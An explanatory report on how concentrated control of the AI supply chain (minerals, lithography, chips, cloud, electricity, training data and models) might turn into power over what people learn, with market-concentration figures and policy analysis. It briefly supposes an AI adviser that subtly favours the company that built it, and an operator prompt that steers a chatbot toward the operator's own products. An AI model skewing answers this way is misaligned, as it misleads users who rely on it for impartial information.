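# Control of the AI supply chain and power over how knowledge is organised

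## What would it mean for a few actors to control how knowledge is organised?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer questions in ordinary language depend on a long supply chain. Semiconductor firms design and make the chips, power companies supply the electricity, developers train models on very large collections of text, and search engines, phones and apps deliver the answers to the public. A small number of companies and states hold large shares of several of these stages. People now ask AI systems many questions that they once took to a library, a newspaper or a search engine. Economists, political theorists and AI researchers have therefore asked whether control of the supply chain could give a firm that owns the systems, or a government that can give orders to the firm, control over what a society reads, learns and believes, and whether anyone could undo that control later.

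### Organising knowledge

Knowledge organisation is a subfield of library and information science. *Knowledge organization*, Hjørland's entry in the subfield's encyclopedia, defines its work as describing, representing, filing and organising documents, subjects and concepts, whether people or computer programs do it. A 1996 definition by Anderson, reproduced in *What is Knowledge Organization (KO)?*, also includes abstracting, the writing of short summaries. In *Knowledge organizing processes*, Hjørland describes a wider sense that includes how a society arranges its schooling, media and scientific journals. The operations that matter most for the question of control are selecting what to keep, classifying it, ranking it, summarising it and crediting the people it came from.

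All five involve judgement. The Dewey Decimal Classification, first published in 1876 and now the most widely used library scheme in the world, sorts books by academic discipline, so a work on water may be shelved under religion, economics, chemistry or meteorology. One school of information scientists holds that any document can be classified in several equally correct ways. Whoever chooses among them decides which books a reader finds side by side. The schemes that spread were not always the most scholarly. Henry Bliss, an American librarian, based a rival to Dewey's scheme on what he took to be the consensus of scientists and educators. Hjørland cites Eugene Garfield, who pioneered the indexing of scientific citations and judged that Bliss had the better mind but Dewey had far more organisational drive.

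Suppose someone wants to know whether she can safely take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. In a medical library she might search MEDLINE, the US government's database of articles from biomedical journals. Other people have already decided which journals it includes and how each article is labelled. Under the National Library of Medicine's *Journal Selection for MEDLINE*, the library judges each journal's scientific and editorial quality before admitting it, with advice from a committee of fifteen. The library's *MEDLINE* fact sheet describes the members as outside experts, and adds that every record carries terms from a controlled list, the Medical Subject Headings. In 2009, according to the library's *Frequently Asked Questions about Indexing for MEDLINE*, specialists in biomedicine analysed each article and chose its headings. A traditional catalogue then lists the matching records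 by date or author, and each record names the authors and the journal. The reader decides which to open and draws her own conclusions from them.

With a search engine, one company takes over more of this. Its software copies pages from the public web into an index, and a ranking program orders them using signals such as the words on the page and the links that point to it. The company's engineers choose and change the signals, and they do not publish the full details. Hardly anyone assigns headings, because statistical matching has replaced them. Hjørland quotes Stephen Robertson, a leading researcher on information retrieval, as saying that the statistical methods won, but Hjørland maintains that serious purposes such as medical decisions still call for the older kind of database. The woman gets a page of links on which a hospital may appear next to a pharmacy chain and a discussion forum.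 She still picks which to read, and she can see who published each.

An AI assistant gives her a few paragraphs instead. They might tell her that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the drugs that lower it, and that she should ask a pharmacist. By then the developer has chosen the text the model learned from, and training has fixed how the model classifies her question, which considerations it puts first and what it leaves out. The assistant may or may not name its sources. The developer and whichever company put the assistant in front of her now make decisions that the library route divided among a committee, indexers, authors and the reader. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), an article on the governance of AI, describes systems that filter, rank and interpret information as a dominant "epistemic infrastructure" (epistemic means having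 to do with knowledge). On its argument, these systems have a hold on what counts as known because people treat their outputs as reliable, whether or not the answers are right.

### How a language model comes to an answer

The model inside such an assistant is a program that takes a stretch of text, computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, picks one, and repeats. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In *pre-training*, the developer has the model predict the next fragment across a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. What that text contains about ibuprofen, how often, and from whom shapes what the model later produces. After pre-training, the model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In *post-training*, the developer trains it further, using sample answers, ratings from people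 or other models, or written principles, until it answers the way the developer wants. At this stage the developer decides how cautious the model is about medicines, when it refuses, and whether it presents one view of a disputed matter or several.

Two more things can influence a model's answers when someone uses it. The first is the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that an operator gives the model before the user writes anything. The operator may be the developer or another company, such as a pharmacy chain that rents the model for its website and wants it to mention the chain's own brand of painkiller. Users do not normally see these instructions. The second is *retrieval*, in which software fetches documents after the user asks a question and adds them to the model's input for use in the answer. Someone has to choose which index to search and how to rank the results, so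 a search engine's ranking can still affect an assistant's answer when the user no longer sees a list of links.

Pre-training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, while an operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes and apply it to every conversation at once. Different actors can also control different stages. Anyone with the hardware can download and run an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters the developer has published, and can then write a new system prompt or train the model further. They still start from what the model learned in the original developer's pre-training.

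### Layers and concentration

A *layer* is one stage in producing or delivering AI. Analysts divide the chain differently. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, as reported in Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains*, count computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications, while the economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the chain back to refined minerals. For a question about knowledge, the relevant layers are chips, electricity, data, models and distribution. Cloud companies connect chips and electricity to models by housing chips in data centres and renting out their use. The distribution layer contains the *distribution platforms*, the services through which people reach information or AI: search engines, operating systems, browsers, app stores, social networks and assistants.

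*Upstream* means nearer the raw inputs, and *downstream* means nearer the person who uses the system. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organisation upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's work on AI. They used an automated search of more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations. The network looks less like a chain than the name suggests. For instance, data from users flows back to developers, and one company can be another's supplier in one deal and its customer in the next. The map leaves out private contracts and is densest around the large model developers the search started from. Some firms own several layers of the supply chain, which economists call *vertical integration*.

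To compare layers, competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = Σsᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share of firm i in percent. Take a market in which four firms hold 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent. The squares are 3,600, 625, 100 and 25, and the index is 4,350. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, here about 2.3, so this market of four firms is as concentrated as one with little more than two equal ones. A monopoly scores 10,000. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* on mergers treats a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, a line that falls between six equal firms (1,667) and five (2,000). A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two shares. If the firms with 25 and 10 percent joined, they would add 500 points, five times the increase that the guideline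 calls significant.

The index has several limits. Akimitsu cites the competition economist Carl Shapiro's caution that a firm may gain share simply by being more efficient and that much depends on how the market is defined. The score also depends on the unit counted, and by Akimitsu's figures the developers of leading models score near 500 by firm and above 5,000 by country. The index measures shares of sales or use, not content. A market with ten rival assistants trained on much the same text could score low on the HHI even if the assistants gave much the same answers. The convergence of answers, ideas or errors because many people use the same or similar models is known as *homogenisation*.

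### Withholding and steering

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power to mean an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even against resistance. In the AI supply chain, this ability takes two forms that are easy to confuse.

The *power to withhold* is the ability to deny others an input without choosing what they do with it. It is greatest at a *chokepoint*, a stage that everything downstream needs and that one or very few suppliers control. Akimitsu's recurring example is gallium, a metal that some chips need. China produces nearly all of it, and began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. The effect of such a measure depends little on price. If gallium makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by about a tenth of a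 percent, but a maker who can't get any gallium can't produce those chips.

The *power to steer* is the ability to choose what an AI system says, omits or recommends. Whoever controls post-training has this power, and so, within limits, does whoever writes the system prompt or picks the sources for retrieval. A sole supplier of chipmaking machines could delay a developer's next model for years without changing the answer about ibuprofen. The pharmacy chain could change that answer today, even though it has no control over the supply of chips.

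Control of the AI supply chain can lead to power over how knowledge is organised. A supplier may attach conditions to an input, or may practise *foreclosure*, which means using control of an input or a sales channel to keep rivals out of another market. Foreclosure reduces the number of parties who can decide what models say, although it doesn't itself determine what any model says.

### The claim in six links

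Put together, the worry is a chain of six statements, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

1. **The layers are concentrated.** A few firms or states control most of one or more layers, including at least one that the rest cannot do without.
2. **Control passes from one layer to the next.** Those who hold chips or data centres gain a decisive say over models, or those who hold models gain one over distribution, through ownership, contracts or foreclosure.
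3. **Owners can steer answers.** They, or governments acting through them, can shift what a model says on a chosen subject, reliably and across millions of conversations.
4. **People rely on those answers.** They use them in place of other sources, and seldom check.
5. **Beliefs follow.** What people think changes in the direction of the answers, and the change lasts.
6. **Correction fails.** Competitors, courts, journalists, scientists and voters either do not notice or cannot reverse it. The outcome is *lock-in*, a state in which a distribution of power or a set of beliefs has become very unlikely to be reversed.

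If each of the six links in this chain had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about a quarter of the time. But some actors can skip links. A government that can order a developer to change its model doesn't need the second link, and a company that already runs the most popular assistant can start at the third. Widespread use of similar models could also narrow what people believe without anyone intending it.

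### Who makes the claim

Competition economists are mostly concerned with the first two links. Akimitsu considers Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra's economics the most rigorous on the subject. They argue that large developers get more out of computing power, data and talent than small ones do, which pushes the market for general-purpose models towards a few firms. The UK's competition authority also centred its 2023 review on models and treated computing power as a barrier to entry. Akimitsu thinks both focus on the wrong part of the chain, because the severe concentration is upstream, among foreign firms and states that competition law cannot reach. All of them see the harm as lost choice, blocked entry, higher prices or interrupted supply, so on this view it would not be a problem if several competing firms sold the same slanted answer.

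In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, the political scientist Stanger (2026) objects that the same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and rewrites the terms of use at will, while users have no vote and cannot take their accumulated history to a rival. She calls this "authoritarian in structure" whatever the owners intend. Because she objects to the ability to steer and the lack of any way out, her argument depends on neither the fifth link nor proof of abuse, and it would stand even if every answer were accurate and nobody's beliefs had changed. Her essay proposes AI systems governed by libraries and other civic bodies as an alternative, and does not measure what users come to believe. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues treat some AI systems as actors in society in their own right, alongside people, states and enterprises, which would mean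 that part of the influence belongs to no owner.

Researchers on extreme power concentration set the strictest test. Stead and Hobbs require that AI let one actor or a small group acquire power, that this severely disempower most people, and that the arrangement become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Their test therefore depends on the sixth link, which the economists barely discuss. These researchers also differ in treating control over knowledge as a means to power over other things. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists interference with people's understanding as one of three routes, alongside the seizure of institutions and overwhelming wealth. For example, an AI adviser might subtly favour the company that built it, either because the company trained it to or because nobody thought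 about how its training might skew it. 80,000 Hours calls interference with understanding the least studied route, and doubts that it would lead to extreme concentration on its own.

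## How concentrated are chips, electricity and computing power?

The first step in the argument is that a few firms or states control at least one layer that the rest cannot do without. In an August 2026 preprint, Akimitsu scored most of the physical layers on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). The scores range from about 1,150 for the use of leading models, well below the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market, to 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips.

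| Step | Unit counted | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | Firm | 19% (one provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud services | Firm | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | Firm | 74% (three firms together) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Firm | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | Firm | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography | Firm | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
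| Cobalt refining | Country | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
| Rare-earth processing | Country | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | Country | 93% (China) | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | Country | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

### What the scores rest on

Akimitsu computes the index for each step from published market shares. Where a source groups small suppliers together, Akimitsu leaves their combined share out, so each score is a minimum. This hardly affects scores near the top of the scale, because a single share of 90 percent gives 90² = 8,100 and the suppliers of the other 10 percent could add at most 100 points. The scores for packaging, rare earths, graphite and cobalt are the leader's share squared, so they give no information beyond that share. The score for memory depends on all three suppliers (shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent would give exactly 4,174).

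The underlying numbers vary in quality, and Akimitsu grades each one as measured, derived, modelled or a proxy. The gallium shares are official figures from the US Geological Survey. The memory and packaging shares are market-research firms' estimates rather than audited counts. For cloud services, revenue is used as a proxy for installed computers. Anyone can download the data and code and recompute the scores.

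The lowest concentration score, for model usage, is also the least reliable. It is based on each provider's share of traffic on 20 July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to models from many companies. The largest provider had 19 percent and no other reached 16 percent. These figures exclude people who use ChatGPT on their phones, and developers who sign up to a routing service want to switch between models. Akimitsu calls the figure a proxy and a snapshot but still concludes that models are the least concentrated part of the chain. The data can't support that conclusion for the assistants the public uses.

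The unit also changes partway down the table, from firms to countries, which explains part of the rise in scores. Developers of leading models score low when counted by firm but close to cobalt refining when counted by country. The index also doesn't measure how long a new supplier would take to enter a market. Two markets with the same score are very different if entry would take one year in the first and fifteen in the second.

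### From cloud services to lithography

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 26, 19 and 16 percent of the world's cloud revenue, according to figures from the market researcher Synergy in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Their shares two quarters earlier were 28, 21 and 14 percent, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026). Companies that specialise in renting out AI chips are taking business from the older providers, and SpaceX, which launched its cloud services only in 2026, already had about 3 percent. Adding the smaller shares listed in ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) brings the index to about 1,350, a little below Akimitsu's figure.

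National markets can be more concentrated than the world market. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* collects the findings of competition authorities that studied cloud services in 2022 and 2023. They put Amazon's share of their markets at between 40 and 62 percent. A 62 percent share alone adds 3,844 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration, so a customer in one of those countries may face a highly concentrated market even though the world figure looks moderate.

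The most important computers for AI contain accelerators, chips that carry out many calculations at once. Nvidia designs most of them. Akimitsu puts its share at 86 percent, which alone would score 7,396 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, and the OECD puts its share of the graphics processors used for AI at over 80 percent. Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity must be smaller, because Google designs accelerators for itself. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google's chips had the capacity of almost 4 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, about a fifth of the world total.

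Designing a chip to rival Nvidia's takes years of research, thousands of engineers and hundreds of millions of dollars. The designer must then persuade customers to give up CUDA, Nvidia's software, which has become the industry standard for running AI on such chips. AMD, the closest competitor, has struggled to catch up, and Intel has won only a very small share. Google has made more progress. By late 2026 it was selling its AI chips to other data-centre operators, and TelecomTV reports that these sales contributed meaningfully to its cloud revenue growth.

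Nearly all of these designers depend on one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC's management said in 2024 that 99 percent of the world's AI accelerators relied on its technology. The OECD puts TSMC's share at above 60 percent of all contract chipmaking and 90 percent for the most advanced chips. More competition among designers would therefore do little to reduce dependence on TSMC. A leading-edge plant takes years to build and pays off only at very large scale. Samsung has won some orders for custom accelerators, and Intel has reportedly begun large-scale production of advanced chips in the United States after an investment of $32 billion.

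TSMC also leads in advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit. Its 90 percent share is weaker evidence of dominance than it looks, because the figure refers to CoWoS, TSMC's own name for its process, and so results largely from a narrow definition of the market. The OECD notes that there is less public information on packaging shares, and that Samsung and Intel have been expanding their own packaging capacity.

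High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply all of it. SK Hynix had more than half the market in 2025, but a research director at Counterpoint, which tracks memory sales, expects Samsung to take first place in 2027, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). He also expects the manufacturers' main new factories to start production only in 2028, so a buyer short of memory in late 2026 may wait more than a year for extra supply.

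The Chinese company CXMT has entered the wider market for DRAM, the class of working memory that includes high-bandwidth memory, as a fourth supplier. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives Samsung 38 percent of the market, SK Hynix 29, Micron 21 and CXMT 9, for an HHI of about 2,800. CXMT had nearly doubled its share in a year, and a planned second factory in Beijing would bring its output close to Samsung's, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). It is not yet known how much of that output will be high-bandwidth memory.

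Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. Nikon and Canon make other kinds of lithography machine but have never brought an EUV machine to market. ASML relies on a large network of specialised suppliers. It has bought the firm that makes its light sources, and it owns 24.9 percent of the Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optical parts. A newcomer would have to reproduce much of that network as well as the machine itself. EUV lithography is therefore probably the hardest step in the chain to replace, though it is far removed from the text that AI systems show to readers.

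### Refined minerals

Chips and data centres need metals that few plants refine, and China has most of those plants but a much smaller share of the ore. By Akimitsu's figures, China holds 1.3 percent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 percent of the metal. For graphite, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, is 1,833 for reserves, 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing. It rises in the same way for every mineral with reported reserves. Akimitsu infers that the concentration comes from investment, not geology, so other countries could in principle reduce it by building their own capacity.

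Gallium is the clearest case. Bauxite contains traces of it, which producers recover while refining the bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Akimitsu cites a peer-reviewed estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium output. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped production when cheaper Chinese metal appeared, and a new producer would face the same risk. Although recovery needs only extra equipment at a working refinery, Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) forecast that no Western project would reach large-scale production within twelve months.

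Other minerals would take longer. Akimitsu says a new mine usually starts producing at least ten years after the deposit is discovered, and construction takes four or five of those years. Akimitsu worries most about tungsten and rare-earth processing, where substitutes perform much worse. The usual replacement for a rare-earth magnet, for example, has about a tenth of its magnetic strength.

### Losing an input and paying more for it

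Akimitsu uses a short formula to show why losing an input such as gallium matters so much more than paying extra for it. Write C for the unit cost of a product, p for the price of one input and θ for the share of the cost that goes on that input. Then:

∂ln C / ∂ln p = θ

If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises that cost by θ percent. If the share is 2 percent, doubling the input's price raises the product's cost by 2 percent, or slightly less if the maker can use less of the input. If the input disappears and nothing can replace it, the maker produces nothing, and the money spent on the other 98 percent is wasted.

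The argument is weaker for expensive inputs. Global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly five times that of a year earlier, and IT之家 reports that higher prices drove most of the growth. Device makers could still buy memory, but they paid more for it.

Supply cut-offs also block less trade than the arithmetic implies. After China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, the price outside China rose sharply and US buyers ran short. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that some companies then brought the metal in through third countries. A ban aimed at one country works fully only if the banning state can also stop its other customers from reselling the goods there.

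### Electricity

Akimitsu reports no HHI for electricity, because delays limit supply rather than a dominant seller. A typical new power plant in the United States spends about five years in the queue for a grid connection, compared with under two in 2008, and projects totalling about 2,600 gigawatts are waiting. New transmission lines can take another four to eight years. Data centres used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, and projections for 2028 range from 6.7 to 12 percent.

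Rich companies have ways round the queue. One is to generate power on site. Data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and according to Van de Graaf (2025) in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, the country's grid operator froze new projects in 2022 except for those that could generate their own power. Another is a power purchase agreement, in which a buyer commits to buying a plant's output for years ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have each signed agreements worth billions of dollars. According to the OECD, large technology companies have also bought stakes in energy suppliers and invested in restarting closed nuclear plants. Power is the largest running cost of a data centre but a small part of the total cost once the chips are included, so these companies can afford to pay well above the usual rate to get it sooner.

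No company or government controls electricity worldwide in the way that ASML controls lithography, but governments can refuse permission for data centres on their own territory. Singapore halted approvals in 2019 and now allows new data centres only under strict efficiency rules. Companies have less power to exclude a rival. Firms with capital have an advantage in securing electricity, and one that contracts for most of the new supply in a region leaves less for the next applicant, but the contract gives it no right to disconnect anybody. A developer shut out of one place can also build elsewhere. One campus planned in Abu Dhabi would draw 5 gigawatts, more than two and a half times what OpenAI had in all its data centres at the end of 2025.

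### Who owns the computing capacity

Epoch AI estimates that five US companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned about 25 percent and Meta about 10 percent. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any of the four largest American owners.

These figures are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* combines chipmakers' accounts with analysts' estimates and press reports, and converts different chips to a common unit based on their theoretical peak speed. It leaves out chips smuggled into China and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* instead uses the performance of clusters of graphics processors, and puts the United States' share at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent as of May 2025.

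Ownership is only moderately concentrated by firm. If Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle evenly divided the 36 percentage points left over from Google and Meta, the five firms would have an HHI of about 1,160. Even the most uneven split that kept Google in the lead would leave it below 1,500. Concentration by country is much higher, with Segal's shares giving an HHI of at least 5,850.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the most computing power of any AI developer at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.6 million and Anthropic with 1.2 million. The margins of error for the top two overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, some of which also build competing models. OpenAI has contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google, which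 leaves it less exposed to any one of them refusing to supply it.

Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models and the software that picks posts and advertisements for social networks. The share left for others could shrink fast. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started from a fifth of world capacity and grew a third faster than the total each year, they would use about 80 percent of it within five years. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that such growth could continue without a drastic change in the economy.

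### Chokepoints held by firms and by states

Firms hold the chokepoints in lithography, chipmaking and accelerators, and they lose revenue when they turn customers away, but governments can order them to do so. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has loudly opposed strict controls on chip exports, yet official Nvidia sales to China paused in 2025 after Washington tightened the rules on one of its chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department also restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* (2026) reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers responded by suspending some shipments to Chinese customers. If that is right, US rules can reach firms in other countries.

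China uses its minerals in a similar way. It imposed the gallium ban in retaliation for American chip controls, suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade truce, and has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), the analyst Bonnie Glaser points out that exporters still need licences and that sales to the US military remain off limits. Officials can decide on each shipment separately, so Beijing keeps most of its leverage while the ban is suspended. The Straits Times credits China's export controls with helping to make Washington back down in the trade war of 2025. Each state can hurt the other, which has so far limited how long either has kept its harshest measures in place.

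Segal warns that technology companies could also act on their own, cutting weaker states off from computing power, data or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. A country with no accelerators of its own would have few ways to retaliate. This risk may matter more than the supply of gallium to a government trying to regulate what an AI assistant tells its citizens.

The OECD is less pessimistic than Akimitsu about what competition authorities can do. Like Akimitsu, it finds few suppliers at each level, but it also finds rapid innovation. It thinks authorities can usefully examine whether firms bundle products to disadvantage competitors.

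Withholding chips from China has hurt it but hasn't kept Chinese models out of use. China's share of world computing capacity has fallen, and although smugglers may have brought in more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, Epoch AI judges that such volumes come nowhere near closing the gap. The controls have also helped Huawei, which has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper specifications. By Akimitsu's count, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 leading models of 2025 and American ones 68. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, though that platform is unrepresentative. Companies with about a twentieth of the world's computing capacity were thus producing nearly half of its leading models, and other people could run those models on hardware that the companies did not own.

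## Who controls the data that models learn from?

No company dominates training data the way ASML dominates lithography. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, consider the supply of training data less concentrated than that of chips or cloud services. But they also think large firms have a growing advantage, because good public text is getting scarce and the big platforms have data that outsiders can't collect.

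### Four kinds of data

Much of a model's general knowledge comes from the open web. Programs called crawlers collect this material by following links and copying pages, and the non-profit Common Crawl publishes archives that many developers use. A developer can do without almost any single site, since thousands of pages explain, for example, what ibuprofen does to blood pressure, but nothing could replace the web as a whole. Anyone can add to the web, including governments that publish propaganda in bulk.

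Newspapers, book publishers and scientific journals own archives that they can license to AI developers. Editors have checked and dated this text, which makes it useful for retrieval as well as training. When one developer licenses an archive, its rivals can often buy something similar, unless the owner has sold exclusive rights or the archive is the only record of its subject, as a small town's newspaper may be.

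Platforms hold the video, posts, mail and maps that people create or use on their services. Gambacorta and Shreeti report that Google, Meta and Microsoft train models on data from services such as Gmail, Facebook and LinkedIn, and that Google changed its terms to allow training on data from Docs and Maps. Video can teach a model how people speak and carry out tasks. Mail and maps probably add less to a model's general knowledge, but they help an assistant answer a particular person. A competitor can't crawl a private mailbox, so it would have to persuade the owner to switch services or connect the account.

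The company that runs an assistant can keep records of users' questions, corrections, ratings and repeated attempts. These records are most useful in post-training, because they show which answers failed. A rival can pay people to write questions and rate answers, but it won't learn from them what millions of users really ask.

### Who refuses AI crawlers

A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask named crawlers to stay away. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new system of consent and payment, cites an audit of large training collections. The audit found that between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text with restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost none to more than 5 percent, and reached over a quarter for text from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4, a widely used collection, and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt.

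*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) cites a finding that 60 percent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with 9 percent of misinformation sites. A developer that obeys these files may therefore get a worse sample of the news than one that ignores them.

Few ordinary websites opt out of AI training so far. Lawenda crawled 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026 and found that between 0.7 percent (Germany) and 3.8 percent (the Czech Republic) had opted out. Many of their owners had not made this choice themselves. In the Czech list, 78 percent of the opt-outs came from default settings chosen by website platforms and hosting companies. Opt-outs set by default applied to 60 to 95 percent of a supplier's sites, while those that owners had to switch on applied to 2.1 percent at most. A single shop-building platform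 can therefore make the decision for most of the sites that opt out in a country.

Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for nearly a fifth of the internet, has similar influence on a larger scale. By September 2025, more than 3.8 million domains used its service to state that their content should not be used for AI training (Cloudflare, 2025). *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a year later 17 percent of Cloudflare's sites were trying to block training. Cloudflare also tried charging crawlers for each page they fetched. In July 2026 it replaced that scheme with one that pays publishers when their content shapes an AI answer. The early partners are two small AI search firms, Ceramic.ai and You.com (The Next Web, 2026).

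A robots.txt file is only a request. According to Sookman, a federal judge in New York ruled in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* in December 2025 that crawling a site against its robots.txt does not break the US ban on circumventing digital locks. EU law gives the request more force by requiring developers of general-purpose models to respect machine-readable refusals. Cloudflare can go further and block crawlers it recognises.

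Refusals also come late. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a dataset built from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt, and found Common Crawl's crawler named in the robots.txt files of 353,000 sites in the dataset. The researchers suspect that the owners refused after Common Crawl had already copied their pages. Firms that crawled early can keep the pages they copied. Newcomers can download older pages from public archives, so they mainly lose access to recent ones.

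### Why sites admit Google's crawler

Google, Microsoft and Apple each use one crawler for search and AI. A site that blocks Googlebot disappears from Google's search results, which few businesses can do without. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5 percent of sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler but only 4 percent blocked Googlebot. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare has claimed that Google accesses about three times as much of the web as OpenAI. In July 2026, Cloudflare put Google's lead over the leading AI companies at about two to one. Cloudflare sells tools for managing crawlers, so it has an interest in these claims. Its ratios also describe access to pages, not how much text ends up in a model.

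Site owners can now separate search from AI use to some extent, but they need more than one setting. They can refuse the training of Google's Gemini models, without affecting search, by adding an entry called Google-Extended to their robots.txt file. This entry doesn't keep a site out of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its links. In June 2026, Google began testing a second setting that keeps sites out of these summaries, on the same day that the UK competition authority ordered it to give publishers more control. Google's *Search generative AI control*, a help page, explains that this setting doesn't affect ranking or training. Sites are included by default, and Google may still use an excluded site's pages to improve Search as a whole, for instance to understand the language of queries.

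Cloudflare had planned to block Googlebot from September 2026 on sites that refuse AI training. Instead, on 15 September it introduced an option that admits the Google, Apple and Microsoft crawlers for search while publishing the site's refusal of training. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, reports that Google and Apple honour such refusals but that Microsoft did not yet support them in robots.txt. Microsoft aims to add support in early 2027. Rijo points out that these crawlers still fetch the page, so sites must rely on each company to keep its word not to train on it. The option blocks crawlers that only collect training data, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

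A publisher that opts out may gain little bargaining power. The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results* argues that Google can build its answers from Reddit, Wikipedia, forums and pages that paraphrase the missing article. Google's help page also warns that content from other sites may resemble what a site owner has withdrawn. This argument probably holds for widely reported news but not for original investigations that nobody has yet rewritten.

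### Licences and lawsuits

Some owners sell access instead. Reddit and the Associated Press licensed their content to Google for training Gemini, according to The Information. In its February 2024 share prospectus, Reddit valued its data licences at $203 million in total, over two to three years. In May 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's deal with the newspaper group News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years. *Web Crawler Restrictions* found that some news sites blocked the popular AI crawlers but allowed the one belonging to a company they had a licence with. A licence can therefore leave rivals without access even if it isn't formally exclusive.

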